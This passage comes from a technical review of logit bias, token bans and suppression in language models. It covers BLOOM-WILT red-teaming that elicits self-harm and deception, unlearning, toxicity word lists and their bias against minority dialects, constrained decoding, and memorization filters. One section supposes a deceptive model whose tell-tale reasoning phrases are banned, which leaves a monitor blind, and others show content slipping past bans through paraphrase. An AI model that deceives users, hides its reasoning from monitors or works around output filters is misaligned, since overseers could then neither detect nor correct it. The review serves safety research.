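| Qwen3.5 4B | 84.3 → 99.1 | 51.0 → 100.0 | 67.6 → 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.5 → 80.4 | 34.6 → 32.2 | 72.6 → 70.4 |

BLOOM-WILT scored higher in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, all except self-harm and deception in Gemma. Skapars and Manino suggest that the self-harm exception may have occurred because Gemma sometimes refused even under the hidden instructions, which limited the tilt's effect. The tilt did not contribute to the increase for deception in Phi, because they had set β to zero.

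The researchers also compared the tilt with a fixed bias towards words associated with the behaviour. On self-harm in Qwen, ordinary BLOOM scored 51.0, the fixed bias 64.7 and the tilt alone 99.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the same conversations, the figures were 44.3, 44.9 and 96.0, so the fixed bias had almost no advantage over ordinary BLOOM. Although the aim here was to produce harm, the comparison supports the view that corrections computed at each step can do much more than a fixed bias.

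The high scores might reflect only the power of the hidden instructions. Skapars and Manino checked that the tilted replies remained about as probable, token by token, as ordinary ones, but this check can miss a single decisive word. In a 250-token reply, replacing a word the model was certain to write with one whose probability is at the 0.0001 limit lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities by less than 4 per cent.

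Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They sampled single replies from the unmodified models until the highest-scoring reply in each scenario scored, on average, as high as one tilted reply. This worked in all six combinations they tried and took between 11 and 898 replies per scenario, with the most needed for self-harm in Qwen. Replies with equally bad scores were therefore within the models' ordinary range, even if some were rare. Rarity gives limited protection in a widely used product, because a harmful reply that occurs once in 900 replies would occur about 1,100 times in a million.

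These models had only their developers' training and no logit bias, so the experiment does not measure how much of a behaviour survives a token ban. It does show that a model can do fairly well in ordinary tests and still have a tendency that a more intensive search will uncover. On self-harm, Qwen looked much safer than Llama under ordinary BLOOM, but both scored close to 100 under BLOOM-WILT.

### Removing knowledge and suppressing output

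Calling logit control a mask implies that some other method would remove what it hides. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, suggests that fine-tuning, the obvious alternative, often leaves the knowledge in place too.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal from suppression. Removal means that certain training data no longer influence the weights, and the standard way to guarantee this is to train a new model without them. Suppression is an attempt to keep certain content out of the output, whatever the weights contain.

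They argue that removing data from a model and blocking it in the output cannot replace each other. If a law required a company to remove someone's data from a model, blocking that person's name in the output would probably not be enough. Removal does not guarantee that the data will stay out of the output either, because a model trained without a particular phone number could still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

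Suppression may even depend on the knowledge it hides. Bogen and colleagues point out that an output filter has to recognize Spider-Man to block pictures of him. Similarly, DExperts derives its corrections partly from an anti-expert model that has learned to write toxic comments.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, classifies logit subtraction and token blocking as suppression. It concludes that the main methods intended to remove knowledge probably only suppress it too. Most of these use gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted material and so makes the model worse at reproducing it. In one study the survey covers, researchers recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimized strings to the prompts. In others, the knowledge returned after a little further training on harmless material.

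Activation measurements suggest a reason. After gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten material produced activations quite unlike those for other questions, including ones about material the model had never seen. If gradient ascent had removed the knowledge, the activations for forgotten and unseen material should have been similar. The model seems to have detected the topic and responded as if the knowledge were missing.

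Recovering an answer does not always prove that the model still knew it. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that directly alter the numbers representing a prompt inside the model. These attacks are powerful enough to make a model output facts it never learned, so they cannot reliably show whether unlearning has failed. The same caution applies to any strong method of bringing out hidden behaviour, so Skapars and Manino's comparison with ordinary sampling matters.

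*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) supports a similar conclusion about fine-tuning, based mostly on small models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning rarely changed the models' underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few further steps of training on a relevant task brought the hidden capabilities back.

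Tran and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, because part of the effect of the safety training they studied amounted to a token bias stored in the weights. In theory, the ideal logit correction and ideal training towards the same objective give every response the same probability, so nobody could tell them apart from conversations alone while the correction is on.

The charge of masking also applies to fine-tuning. Someone who controls the software can undo a token bias more easily than fine-tuning. But for someone who can only type prompts, a token bias may be harder to get around, because a clever prompt can overcome fine-tuning, while no prompt can make the software choose a banned token.

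### When the output is all that matters

Suppression can be an improvement for people who see only the output. If a ban keeps a slur out of a message, the recipient avoids the insult even though the model could have written the word. Ren and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses, as long as the model does not reproduce the unwanted material in expected use. Bogen and colleagues think suppression could satisfy some legal requirements.

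The conclusion of the masking argument is that logit control does not change the behaviour. This is true if "behaviour" means what the network would write without the correction, but then it adds little to the statement that the weights are unchanged. Whenever the correction works, it does change behaviour in the sense of what users receive.

The argument is strongest when someone has to predict what the model will do in a new setting. A developer may want to use the same weights in another product, or an auditor may have to decide whether it is safe to give an agent new tools. A ban keeps its target words out of the output whatever the model's tendencies are, so they can learn very little about those tendencies from the words' absence.

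### A slur, a tool call and a lie

Banning a slur leaves the model able to recognize the word in a user's message and explain why it is offensive, abilities the operator often wants to keep. A tendency towards hostility may also remain, and the model could express it in other words. But if the operator's aim was to keep that word out of the output, the ban has achieved it.

If an agent can delete customer records only by writing the name of a deletion tool, an operator can prevent the deletion by banning that name, even if the network still gives it a high logit. Calling the ban a mask would therefore be misleading. But if the agent can also run commands on the database, it might delete the same records that way. Withdrawing its permission to delete records would be safer than banning the name of one tool.

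Banning words is much less useful when the words are only signs of the conduct. Suppose a model sometimes deceives users, and a monitor catches it by searching its written reasoning for phrases about keeping users from finding out. If the operator bans those phrases, the model can still make the same false statements, because the statements do not contain them. Yu and colleagues' larger model kept checking its work without "wait" and "hmm", and a deceptive model might likewise keep deceiving. Yu and colleagues did not test deception, however, and a ban could disrupt it if the model needed the phrases to plan what to say.

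If the deception continues, the ban makes it harder to detect. Suppose 2 per cent of transcripts are deceptive, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the honest ones. Before the ban, an unflagged transcript has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being deceptive. After the ban, the monitor flags nothing, so the chance rises to 2 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know about the ban would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

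## Whether harm lies in particular words

How much harm an operator can prevent with a word list depends on how much harmful text contains words that are harmful in themselves. Banning a slur prevents harm because the word itself is the insult. If an operator bans the phrases in which a model plans a lie, however, the model may still lie and just leave less evidence of the plan. Most of the measurements concern toxic language, the kind of harm most likely to show in the vocabulary, so word lists should perform better in them than they would against other harms.

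### Banning swear words in GPT-2

*RealToxicityPrompts* tested word lists in 2020 on the smallest version of GPT-2. Perspective rated about 22,000 of the prompts as toxic and about 77,000 as non-toxic. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.

One method applied sequence bans to a public list of profanity and slurs. Another, vocabulary shifting, learned a fixed bias for every token. The researchers kept GPT-2's weights constant and used a balanced sample of very toxic and very mild web documents to train two lists of biases, one to help the model predict the toxic documents and one to help it predict the mild ones. During generation, they multiplied the biases for mild text by three and added them to the logits at every step.

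The researchers compared these methods with two kinds of further training. One used only non-toxic documents. The other began each document with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label, then used the non-toxic label in every prompt. They also tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden states as it writes. The table gives toxicity probabilities.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
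|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Further training with labels | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Word ban | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The word ban needed no training and did about as well as further training with labels, but it had much less effect than further training on non-toxic text.

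The ban reduced toxicity by more than the fall from 0.88 to 0.81 suggests, because toxicity probability changes slowly when most prompts produce at least one toxic continuation. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, 8.1 per cent of single continuations would be toxic without the ban and 6.4 per cent with it. On this rough calculation, the ban prevented about a fifth of toxic continuations, and further training on non-toxic text prevented more than half.

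PPLM's lead is doubtful. It took 14 seconds per continuation, so the researchers generated only 10 for each prompt, and they used a larger GPT-2. With 25 continuations, PPLM's toxicity probability on toxic prompts would have been between 0.49 and 0.81. The upper limit, which assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, is no better than the word ban. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) later reported that PPLM, applied to a different model, reduced the toxicity probability on toxic prompts only from 0.87 to 0.76 with 25 continuations.

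### Adding a word list to context-dependent control

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, found a much larger effect when they banned 403 words from the same public list. They added the ban to SASA, a method that adjusts each candidate token's logit according to how toxic that token would make the text so far.

SASA uses the model's own representation of the text, a long list of numbers called an embedding. Ko and colleagues collected embeddings for about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and 600,000 comments with some degree of toxicity. They then calculated a flat boundary between the two groups. If μ₁ is the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, μ₂ is the average for the toxic ones, and Σ is the covariance that the groups share, a text with embedding g has the margin

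m = w · (g − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) / ‖w‖, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2.

Text with a positive margin is on the non-toxic side. At each step, the software calculates the margin the text would have after each likely next token. It converts these margins into positive numbers that sum to one, multiplies them by a strength β, and adds the results to the logits.

In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the likely next words after a toxic prompt were "and" (0.58), "which" (0.31), "even" (0.04), "as" (0.04) and "so" (0.03). SASA raised the probability of "even" to 0.99. None of these five words would be on a list of toxic words. But it is hard to see why "even" should be safer than "and", so an auditor could not check this correction as easily as a ban list.

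The main test ran Llama 2 7B on the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 1,200 on which several unmodified models had all produced highly toxic text. Without correction, Llama 2 had a toxicity probability of 0.974 and a perplexity of 5.28.

| Strength β | Toxicity probability: SASA | SASA and word list | Perplexity: SASA | SASA and word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.495 | 5.72 | 14.15 |
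| 50 | 0.686 | 0.178 | 6.75 | 18.02 |
| 100 | 0.569 | 0.121 | 7.03 | 18.84 |
| 300 | 0.468 | 0.088 | 7.17 | 19.51 |
| 500 | 0.447 | 0.080 | 7.20 | 19.66 |

At the highest strength, the list reduced the toxicity probability from 0.447 to 0.080, but perplexity rose from 7.20 to 19.66. Some loss of fluency is unavoidable on these prompts. When a prompt ends with "they don't give a", banning the obvious next words forces the model to choose an unlikely one.

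One awkward word in each continuation would not explain such a large rise, though. The new perplexity means a typical token became about 2.7 times less probable. For a single word to have this effect on a 20-token continuation, it would have to be about 500 million times less probable than the word it replaced. Either the ban disrupted much more of the text, or a few garbled continuations pulled up the average.

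### Why the list had a larger effect on Llama 2

SASA and the word list complement each other to some extent. Ko and colleagues also scored the continuations for particular kinds of toxicity. At β = 500, SASA alone left a rate of 0.380 for profanity and 0.181 for insults, but less than 0.03 for threats and for attacks on people's identity. A list of swear words is well suited to dealing with the toxicity that remained.

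However, the list also worked well when SASA had very little effect. At β = 10, SASA had lowered the rate for insults only from 0.76 to 0.676, yet adding the list cut the overall toxicity probability from 0.942 to 0.495. By the same rough calculation, the list prevented about three quarters of the remaining toxic continuations, compared with a fifth in GPT-2. Ko and colleagues' table has no row for the list alone, but this result suggests that the list would have had a large effect without SASA.

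The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that the prompts on which every model failed were often toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain opening quotation marks or the beginning of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A fluent model will often complete such a phrase with a swear word, and banning that word then removes the only toxic part of the continuation. The 22,000 toxic prompts in the GPT-2 experiment were not selected because every model failed on them, and they probably allowed more hostility in ordinary words.

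The software may also have applied the two bans differently. If the GPT-2 ban covered only the form of each word without a preceding space, it would have missed most mid-sentence uses, as a bias on "Trump" did in Hugging Face's example. If the Llama 2 ban blocked fragments that swear words share with ordinary words, it would have lowered toxicity and greatly increased perplexity, as in the table. The published descriptions do not settle either point.

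### How the toxicity scorer affects the comparison

The studies used Perspective four years apart, and its scores changed in between. In 2021, Liu and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.128 for DExperts with its large pair of models and 0.217 for GeDi. Ko and colleagues' table, which takes its figures from another paper, lists 0.021 and 0.055. The perplexities match Liu and colleagues' exactly, so the texts were probably the same and only the scorer had changed.

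*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* reports that testing the same models at different times can lead to different conclusions, so a toxicity probability of 0.81 from 2020 is not directly comparable with one of 0.080 from 2024. The change within each experiment is more informative, although a different version of the scorer might have given a different change.

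Perspective's sensitivity to crude words makes word bans look better than they are. Perspective is also less reliable on text written by models. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that when three of its researchers judged 100 continuations from GPT-2, they agreed with Perspective about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for text written by people.

Perspective's other errors make word bans look less effective. The scorer may flag harmless text that contains no swear words, and banning swear words cannot remove those false alarms. Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping every continuation after 20 tokens can cause some false alarms, because it may cut a longer word short and leave only "ass".

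They also found false alarms unrelated to the length limit. They tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model with several combinations of filtered training data, filtered output and PPLM. For each combination, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

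Many of the wrongly flagged continuations mentioned a minority. In the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". An operator who kept adding words to a ban list until Perspective's scores stopped falling would probably ban that word.

Perspective also treated dialects differently. Welbl and colleagues gave models the beginnings of tweets in African American English and White-aligned English. In the model with the most strictly filtered training data, toxicity probability was 0.22 after the African American English prompts and 0.14 after the White-aligned English prompts. Human raters gave average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

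These raters did not judge a word ban, so their results cannot show whether Perspective overestimates or underestimates the ban's effect. To find out, researchers would need to have people compare continuations from the same model with and without the ban.

### Harmless text that the controls suppress

Word lists suppress harmless text when a banned word has a legitimate use. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, cite "sex", "nudity", "erotic" and "tied up" from a list that other researchers used to clean C4, a large collection of web text. A model that could not write "sex" would struggle to explain contraception or fill in a medical form.

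Filtering training data with the list has a different drawback, because the model learns less about the topics on the removed pages. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, note that such lists remove academic discussions of offensive language and a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. They criticize vocabulary shifting on similar grounds, since it also ignores context.

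Taking context into account does not necessarily prevent this harm. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 with GeDi, PPLM, further training on non-toxic comments, and a filter that picked the least toxic of ten continuations. None of these methods used a word list. For the first three, the researchers measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. They left out the filter because it acts only on finished text. A large rise in perplexity means a method has made the model much less likely to write such tweets.

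PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, the gap between dialects grew with the strength of the correction. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English in the unmodified model and almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

Human raters noticed the difference too. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked people to compare the corrected continuations with those from ordinary GPT-2. Raters found the continuations of African American English worse on every measure of quality and particularly likely to change the subject. They preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after African American English prompts as after the others.

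Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the methods to recognize toxicity. Annotators often misjudge African American English as offensive, and many hateful comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier can therefore learn to associate the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. A context-dependent method that relies on such a classifier will steer away from harmless text that an ordinary profanity list might allow.

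An average measure of fluency can hide this damage. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten texts about actresses and accepts everything else. A text about an actress then becomes at most ten times less probable. If the text is 100 tokens long, its average negative log-probability per token rises by at most ln(10)/100, or 0.023, and its perplexity by at most about 2 per cent. Welbl and colleagues prove the general version of this bound and warn that a small change in average loss does not show that a filter treats groups fairly.

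The same caution applies to vocabulary shifting. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, this method raised GPT-2's perplexity on web text only from 18.04 to 19.00, but that average does not show which topics became less likely.

### Harmful sentences made of ordinary words

Schick and colleagues point out that a biased statement may contain no word that belongs on a ban list. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of safety research, gives the example "housewives are completely dependent on their husbands". The sentence is a stereotype, but banning any of its words would interfere with ordinary writing.

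Whether a reply is harmful sometimes depends on the message it answers. Deng and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you", which is harmless unless it follows a hateful message. They cite an earlier study in which language models agreed with toxic messages three times as often as with neutral ones.

The model in Welbl and colleagues' experiments gives indirect evidence of how much toxicity remains when the worst words are filtered from the training data. Its training data came from C4, which had been filtered with a keyword list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. Only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents were toxic by Perspective's measure, compared with 4.3 per cent of GPT-2's training data. Yet the model's toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.87, almost the same as GPT-2's 0.88. Without a prompt, it was 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2. The models differed in other ways, so the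 filter may not explain the whole difference in toxicity.

Schick and colleagues detect bias using what the model has learned about it, without a word list. They run the model once on the ordinary text and again with an introduction stating that the text contains, for example, a threat. If a word is more probable with the introduction, they lower its probability in the ordinary text.

In Ko and colleagues' comparison on the challenging prompts, this method reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.976 to 0.243 but raised perplexity from 6.88 to 23.55. SASA reached a toxicity probability of 0.236 with a perplexity of 15.40. Methods other than word lists can therefore also cause large losses of fluency on these prompts.

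*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses context-dependent control to rewrite toxic training text. A small model trained on hate speech reads the text rewritten so far, and the software lowers the logits of the tokens that this model favours most strongly compared with the main model. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18 after training on the rewritten text. The test prompts included statements that were only implicitly hostile, so the improvement probably didn't come only from removing swear words. But an automatic classifier did the scoring here too.

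Most of these experiments used models without safety training, but Ko and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 chat model, on the challenging prompts. Its toxicity probability was 0.892, and SASA reduced it to 0.171 without a word list. The model's safety training had not stopped it from completing offensive sentences. But this result, like those from DExperts, is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a polite request for dangerous instructions.

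### Which harms a word list can address

Harms differ in how much they depend on exact wording. The table sorts some of the main ones.

| Output | What makes it harmful | What a word list can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slur | Mostly the word itself | Block the listed forms, including in quotations and explanations |
| Private phone number | The exact digits and whose number it is | Block the number if the operator already knows it |
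| Invented package name | Its absence from a registry | Allow only listed names |
| Stereotype | A claim about a group | Very little |
| Wrong medical advice | The patient's circumstances | Very little |
| Manipulation | The speaker's aim and the listener's situation | Very little |
| Instructions for a crime | A workable combination of steps | Block a few specialized terms |
| An agent's command | What the command does and whether the agent has permission | Block particular commands |

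Slurs are the clearest case for a fixed ban, because an operator usually wants to avoid them in any context. There are exceptions, such as a history lesson that quotes a racist speech, and the operator has to decide whether they matter enough to justify a more complicated control.

Exact identifiers also suit lists, but only if the operator can write the list. A company can block the phone number of a customer who complains, but it cannot list every private number that a model may have memorized. Even to block one number, it would have to block each way of writing it, with or without spaces and dashes. Package names are easier because a public registry already contains the permitted ones.

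Instructions for a crime use common verbs, quantities and the names of household objects. Some also need an unusual term, such as the name of a particular chemical, and banning that term might make the instructions harder to follow. But the ban would remove the name from safety warnings and chemistry lessons too.

Manipulation depends even less on vocabulary. "Don't tell your sister yet" could help someone plan a surprise party, or it could isolate a fraud victim from the person most likely to notice. Only a context-dependent method could distinguish these cases, and only if the conversation contained enough information.

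With agents, harm may also depend on facts that appear nowhere in the text. The command "rm -r archive" deletes a folder called "archive", which is routine maintenance if the folder contains old copies of files that exist elsewhere, but destroys a company's only backup if that is what the folder contains. The tokens are identical, so even a method that reads everything written so far cannot tell these cases apart unless somebody has told the agent what is in the folder. An operator could ban "rm", but then the agent couldn't use it to delete temporary files.

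## Whether blocked content returns in other words

An agent that cannot write "rm" may be able to delete a folder with another command, and there are many more ways around a ban in ordinary language. The simplest is to use another form of the same word. In the OpenAI forum post *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a developer tried to keep GPT-3.5 from writing "assume" by banning the two tokens that make up the word, but this did not seem to work. Another user suggested banning " assume" with a space before it, which is a separate token.

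Banning more tokens may only lead the model to write the same content with other tokens. In a 2024 discussion started by the developer xiao.lu, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, another participant banned the two tokens that make up "Hello World" and asked GPT-4o to say the phrase. The model wrote "hello, world!" with different tokens. When the participant banned those too, including the comma and the exclamation mark, the model wrote "Hello World" with extra spaces around it, using tokens that were still allowed. This was a hard test because the prompt asked for that exact phrase, which made every version of it likely.

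In the case xiao.lu reported, GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had to summarize a conversation in which a customer chose online chat over a phone call. With "online" and " online" banned, it used the Russian word for "online" in the middle of an English sentence. Banning the capitalized forms too did not help, and the replacement was sometimes in Korean or another language. An instruction to write only in English had no effect, and an instruction to reply in the user's language turned the whole summary into Spanish. Users in the discussion said that OpenAI's other models used a different English wording. These are anecdotes, but they show that banning every English form of a word can still leave its meaning in the text.

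### Blocking a token after the sentence has led to it

The summary said that the customer preferred to connect "via an", followed by the Russian word. The software had already chosen "via an" when the ban took effect, and few English words fit well after that phrase. "Virtual chat" would have made sense, but only after "a".

Suppose a model starts its response with opening A with a probability of 0.9 and opening B with a probability of 0.1. A leads to a banned word 99 per cent of the time, and B never does. A stepwise ban leaves the probabilities of the openings unchanged and blocks the word only when it is about to appear. Conditioning discards every response that contains the word and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

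| Response | Unmodified model | Stepwise ban | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the banned word | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |
| A, then a substitute | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

The stepwise ban and conditioning both keep the banned word out completely, but they replace it with different things. If the substitute is a misspelling of the banned word, the stepwise ban makes it the usual answer, even though the unmodified model would write it in fewer than one response in a hundred. The stepwise ban makes the smallest possible change to the model's probabilities at each step, but these changes can add up to a large one. Over the whole response, the KL divergence from the unmodified model is 4.1 with the stepwise ban and 2.2 with conditioning, which is the minimum for any method that never produces the word.

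Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general formula for conditioning. The probability of token v after text h should be proportional to

p(v | h) · c(h, v),

where c(h, v) is the chance that the unmodified model, continuing from that point, would finish without breaking the rule. A stepwise ban replaces c with 1 if any permitted ending exists and with 0 if none does. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the right bias on A relative to B is ln(0.01), or −4.6. The stepwise ban applies no bias to A at all, because A has at least one permitted ending.

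The quantity c is the value function with "safe" redefined as "obeys the rule". Cohen and colleagues' ideal correction therefore becomes conditioning as τ approaches zero, when obeying the rule matters more than staying close to the original model. Value-filtered decoding would also handle this case, since it rejects A at the start with any threshold above 0.01.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Mixtral, an open-weight model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, and without constraints it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. They then added a mask that allowed any five-digit string beginning with 1, but only 00000 among those beginning with 0. The success rate fell to 30 per cent. The mask allowed either digit at first, but after a 0 it allowed only more zeros, so the output could not end in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same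 case for a model that assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 permitted strings should then appear one time in 17, but under the mask 00000 appears half the time.

### What it costs to avoid the distortion

Rejection sampling conditions exactly on a rule by generating complete responses and discarding any that break it. The two-opening example would need about nine attempts on average. If every token had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, a 200-token response would need about seven attempts and a 1,000-token response about 23,000.

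Park and colleagues propose ASAp, a method that needs less computation. It records how much probability each attempt lost to forbidden continuations and subtracts that amount before the next attempt. After one attempt through opening A, the method would have recorded that 99 per cent of A's probability is unusable, so the next attempt would choose A 8 per cent of the time. However, the first attempt has the same bias as a stepwise ban, and real text has far more than two paths for the method to learn about. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from Mistral 7B for each of 36 tasks, and on some tasks the probabilities had barely moved towards the target.

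In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion in return for speed. When their software reaches a forbidden token, it goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model had other plausible choices. In the two-opening example, I calculate from its acceptance rule that it would use A about 9 per cent of the time, close to the exact figure of 8 per cent.

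They tested the methods on a demanding rule by instructing Mistral 7B Instruct to avoid a particular vowel while performing five tasks, such as describing elephants. Four AI researchers rated the responses without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5 and, from 1 to 3, whether the response avoided the letter by choosing suitable words. Any response containing the letter automatically received a 1 on the second scale. The last column shows how many times the software ran the model per token of finished text.

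| Method | Quality | Suitable words | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stepwise ban | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The unmodified model used the forbidden vowel every time, despite the instruction. The stepwise ban removed it, but often by dropping letters or swapping in Cyrillic ones that look the same. With "i" banned, the instructions for tying a tie gave measurements in "unches". Melcer and colleagues' method usually found real words instead. ASAp scored badly because the researchers stopped it after 2,000 runs of the model, when it had often produced only a few words. Each method had only 25 responses, each scored by one rater, but the gap in quality between the first two bans in the table is more than twice its standard error.

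Correction takes much less computation when violations are rare. In a programming test, Melcer and colleagues blocked names that the program had not defined. On the 233 tasks where the methods gave different results, a 15-billion-parameter model solved 21.4 per cent unmodified and 22.1 per cent with a stepwise ban. Approximately aligned decoding raised this to 25.9 per cent with 8 per cent more computation, and ASAp to 26.1 per cent with 56 per cent more. In safety uses, correction therefore takes the least computation when a model rarely writes the banned words and the most under a successful jailbreak, when nearly every likely response contains them.

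Other papers propose different compromises. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes repeated random revisions until the results approach the desired probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls exact conditioning generally impractical and trains the model with the mask switched on, so that it learns to avoid openings that lead to poor outputs under the mask. This moves the extra computation from generation to training, but it also changes the model's weights.

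Even perfect conditioning doesn't make the response safe, but it does prevent the ban from making strange substitutes more common. If opening B expresses the same hostile idea in polite words, conditioning raises B's probability from 10 to 92 per cent. The reader then gets a fluent paraphrase instead of the misspelling that a stepwise ban would have produced.

### Near-copies of memorized text

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested what returns after a ban on text that models have memorized from their training data. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, they describe a filter called MemFree. At each step, it checks whether the next token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in the training data. If so, the filter removes that token and the software picks another.

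The training data was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. To make the check fast, the researchers stored the forbidden sequences in a 1.6-gigabyte Bloom filter, a compressed record that never misses a sequence it contains but wrongly flags about 1 per cent of others.

The experiment used GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Each prompt was 50 tokens from a passage in the Pile, and the model generated the next 50 with greedy decoding. Many of the passages occur repeatedly in the Pile, which makes models especially likely to memorize them. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four were not on the filter's list because each occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

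The researchers then measured how closely the new text resembled the original, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. The average score rose with model size when the filter was off, but stayed near 0.6 at every size when it was on. The filter therefore reduced copying, most of all for passages that occurred often, but some of the filtered output was still plainly a copy. Copies passed the filter when the model misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or used a synonym, such as "&" for "and". Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers.

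Near-verbatim copying is easy under a ten-token rule. Changing one token breaks every ten-token sequence that includes it, so the model can copy the next nine tokens before the filter intervenes again. Five changes are enough for a 50-token passage, and the other 45 tokens can match the original. If each token is a word, such a passage has a BLEU score of about 0.76. Ippolito and colleagues counted anything above 0.75 as substantially memorized, a threshold they chose by reading examples. The average score was 0.6, so the text usually differed more from the original than this, probably because one different word can change the model's predictions for the words after it.

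Blocking shorter sequences would catch more near-copies but also more ordinary phrases. The ten-token rule already affects some legitimate writing. The researchers checked how often the reference answers in standard tests contained a blocked sequence. At least one appeared in 88.6 per cent of summaries of American bills, often because of a law's full name, and in 99.6 per cent of a set of Russian texts. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English, so it splits Russian words into many tokens. Ten tokens may cover only a few Russian words, which makes the rule much stricter in Russian than in English.

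The problem also affected GitHub's code assistant, Copilot, which had an option to hide suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues changed the style of the code in the prompt, Copilot suggested memorized code in the new style, which the filter missed. The filter also missed memorized code when Copilot changed capital letters or spacing without such a prompt. In a separate test, a later version of GPT-3 closely reproduced 30 of 42 open-source licences from their opening words, and 25 when those words were all in lower case. A filter that looked for exact matches would have missed the lower-case copies.

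### Whether removing exact copies is enough

A defender of the filter could reply that it was meant to stop exact copies of listed sequences, which it did, and that nobody claimed it would make the model forget anything. Ippolito and colleagues themselves call such filters necessary but not sufficient, and consider exact matching useful for finding obvious cases.

Whether a near-copy is acceptable depends on why the operator wants to prevent copying. If the text is a password, a copy with one wrong character can't be used to log in, though it could still help someone guess the password. If the text is a medical record, changing "and" to "&" doesn't protect the patient, because the reader still learns the diagnosis. If the text is song lyrics, a few misspellings would hardly make the copy acceptable to the songwriter.

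The reply is weakest when the operator uses the filter as evidence of privacy. The count of exact copies fell by a factor of more than 3,000, but the amount of private information in the output may have fallen much less. Ippolito and colleagues found that, even without a filter, including near-copies in the count as much as doubled it. Having people compare the output with the original would give a better measure.

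The experiment is also only indirect evidence about other bans. A model that has memorized a text strongly favors one sequence, and greedy decoding follows it whenever possible. When a slur is banned in an open-ended story, the text can more easily move on to different content. The toxicity experiments show that such bans can reduce toxicity scores, but they do not measure how often hostility returns as a paraphrase.

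### Judging meaning from strings

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no output filter can reliably block a meaning however it is worded. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as "contains no word from this list", from semantic rules, such as "gives no instructions for a crime". Software can check a syntactic rule on the string itself, but a semantic rule depends on what the string means.

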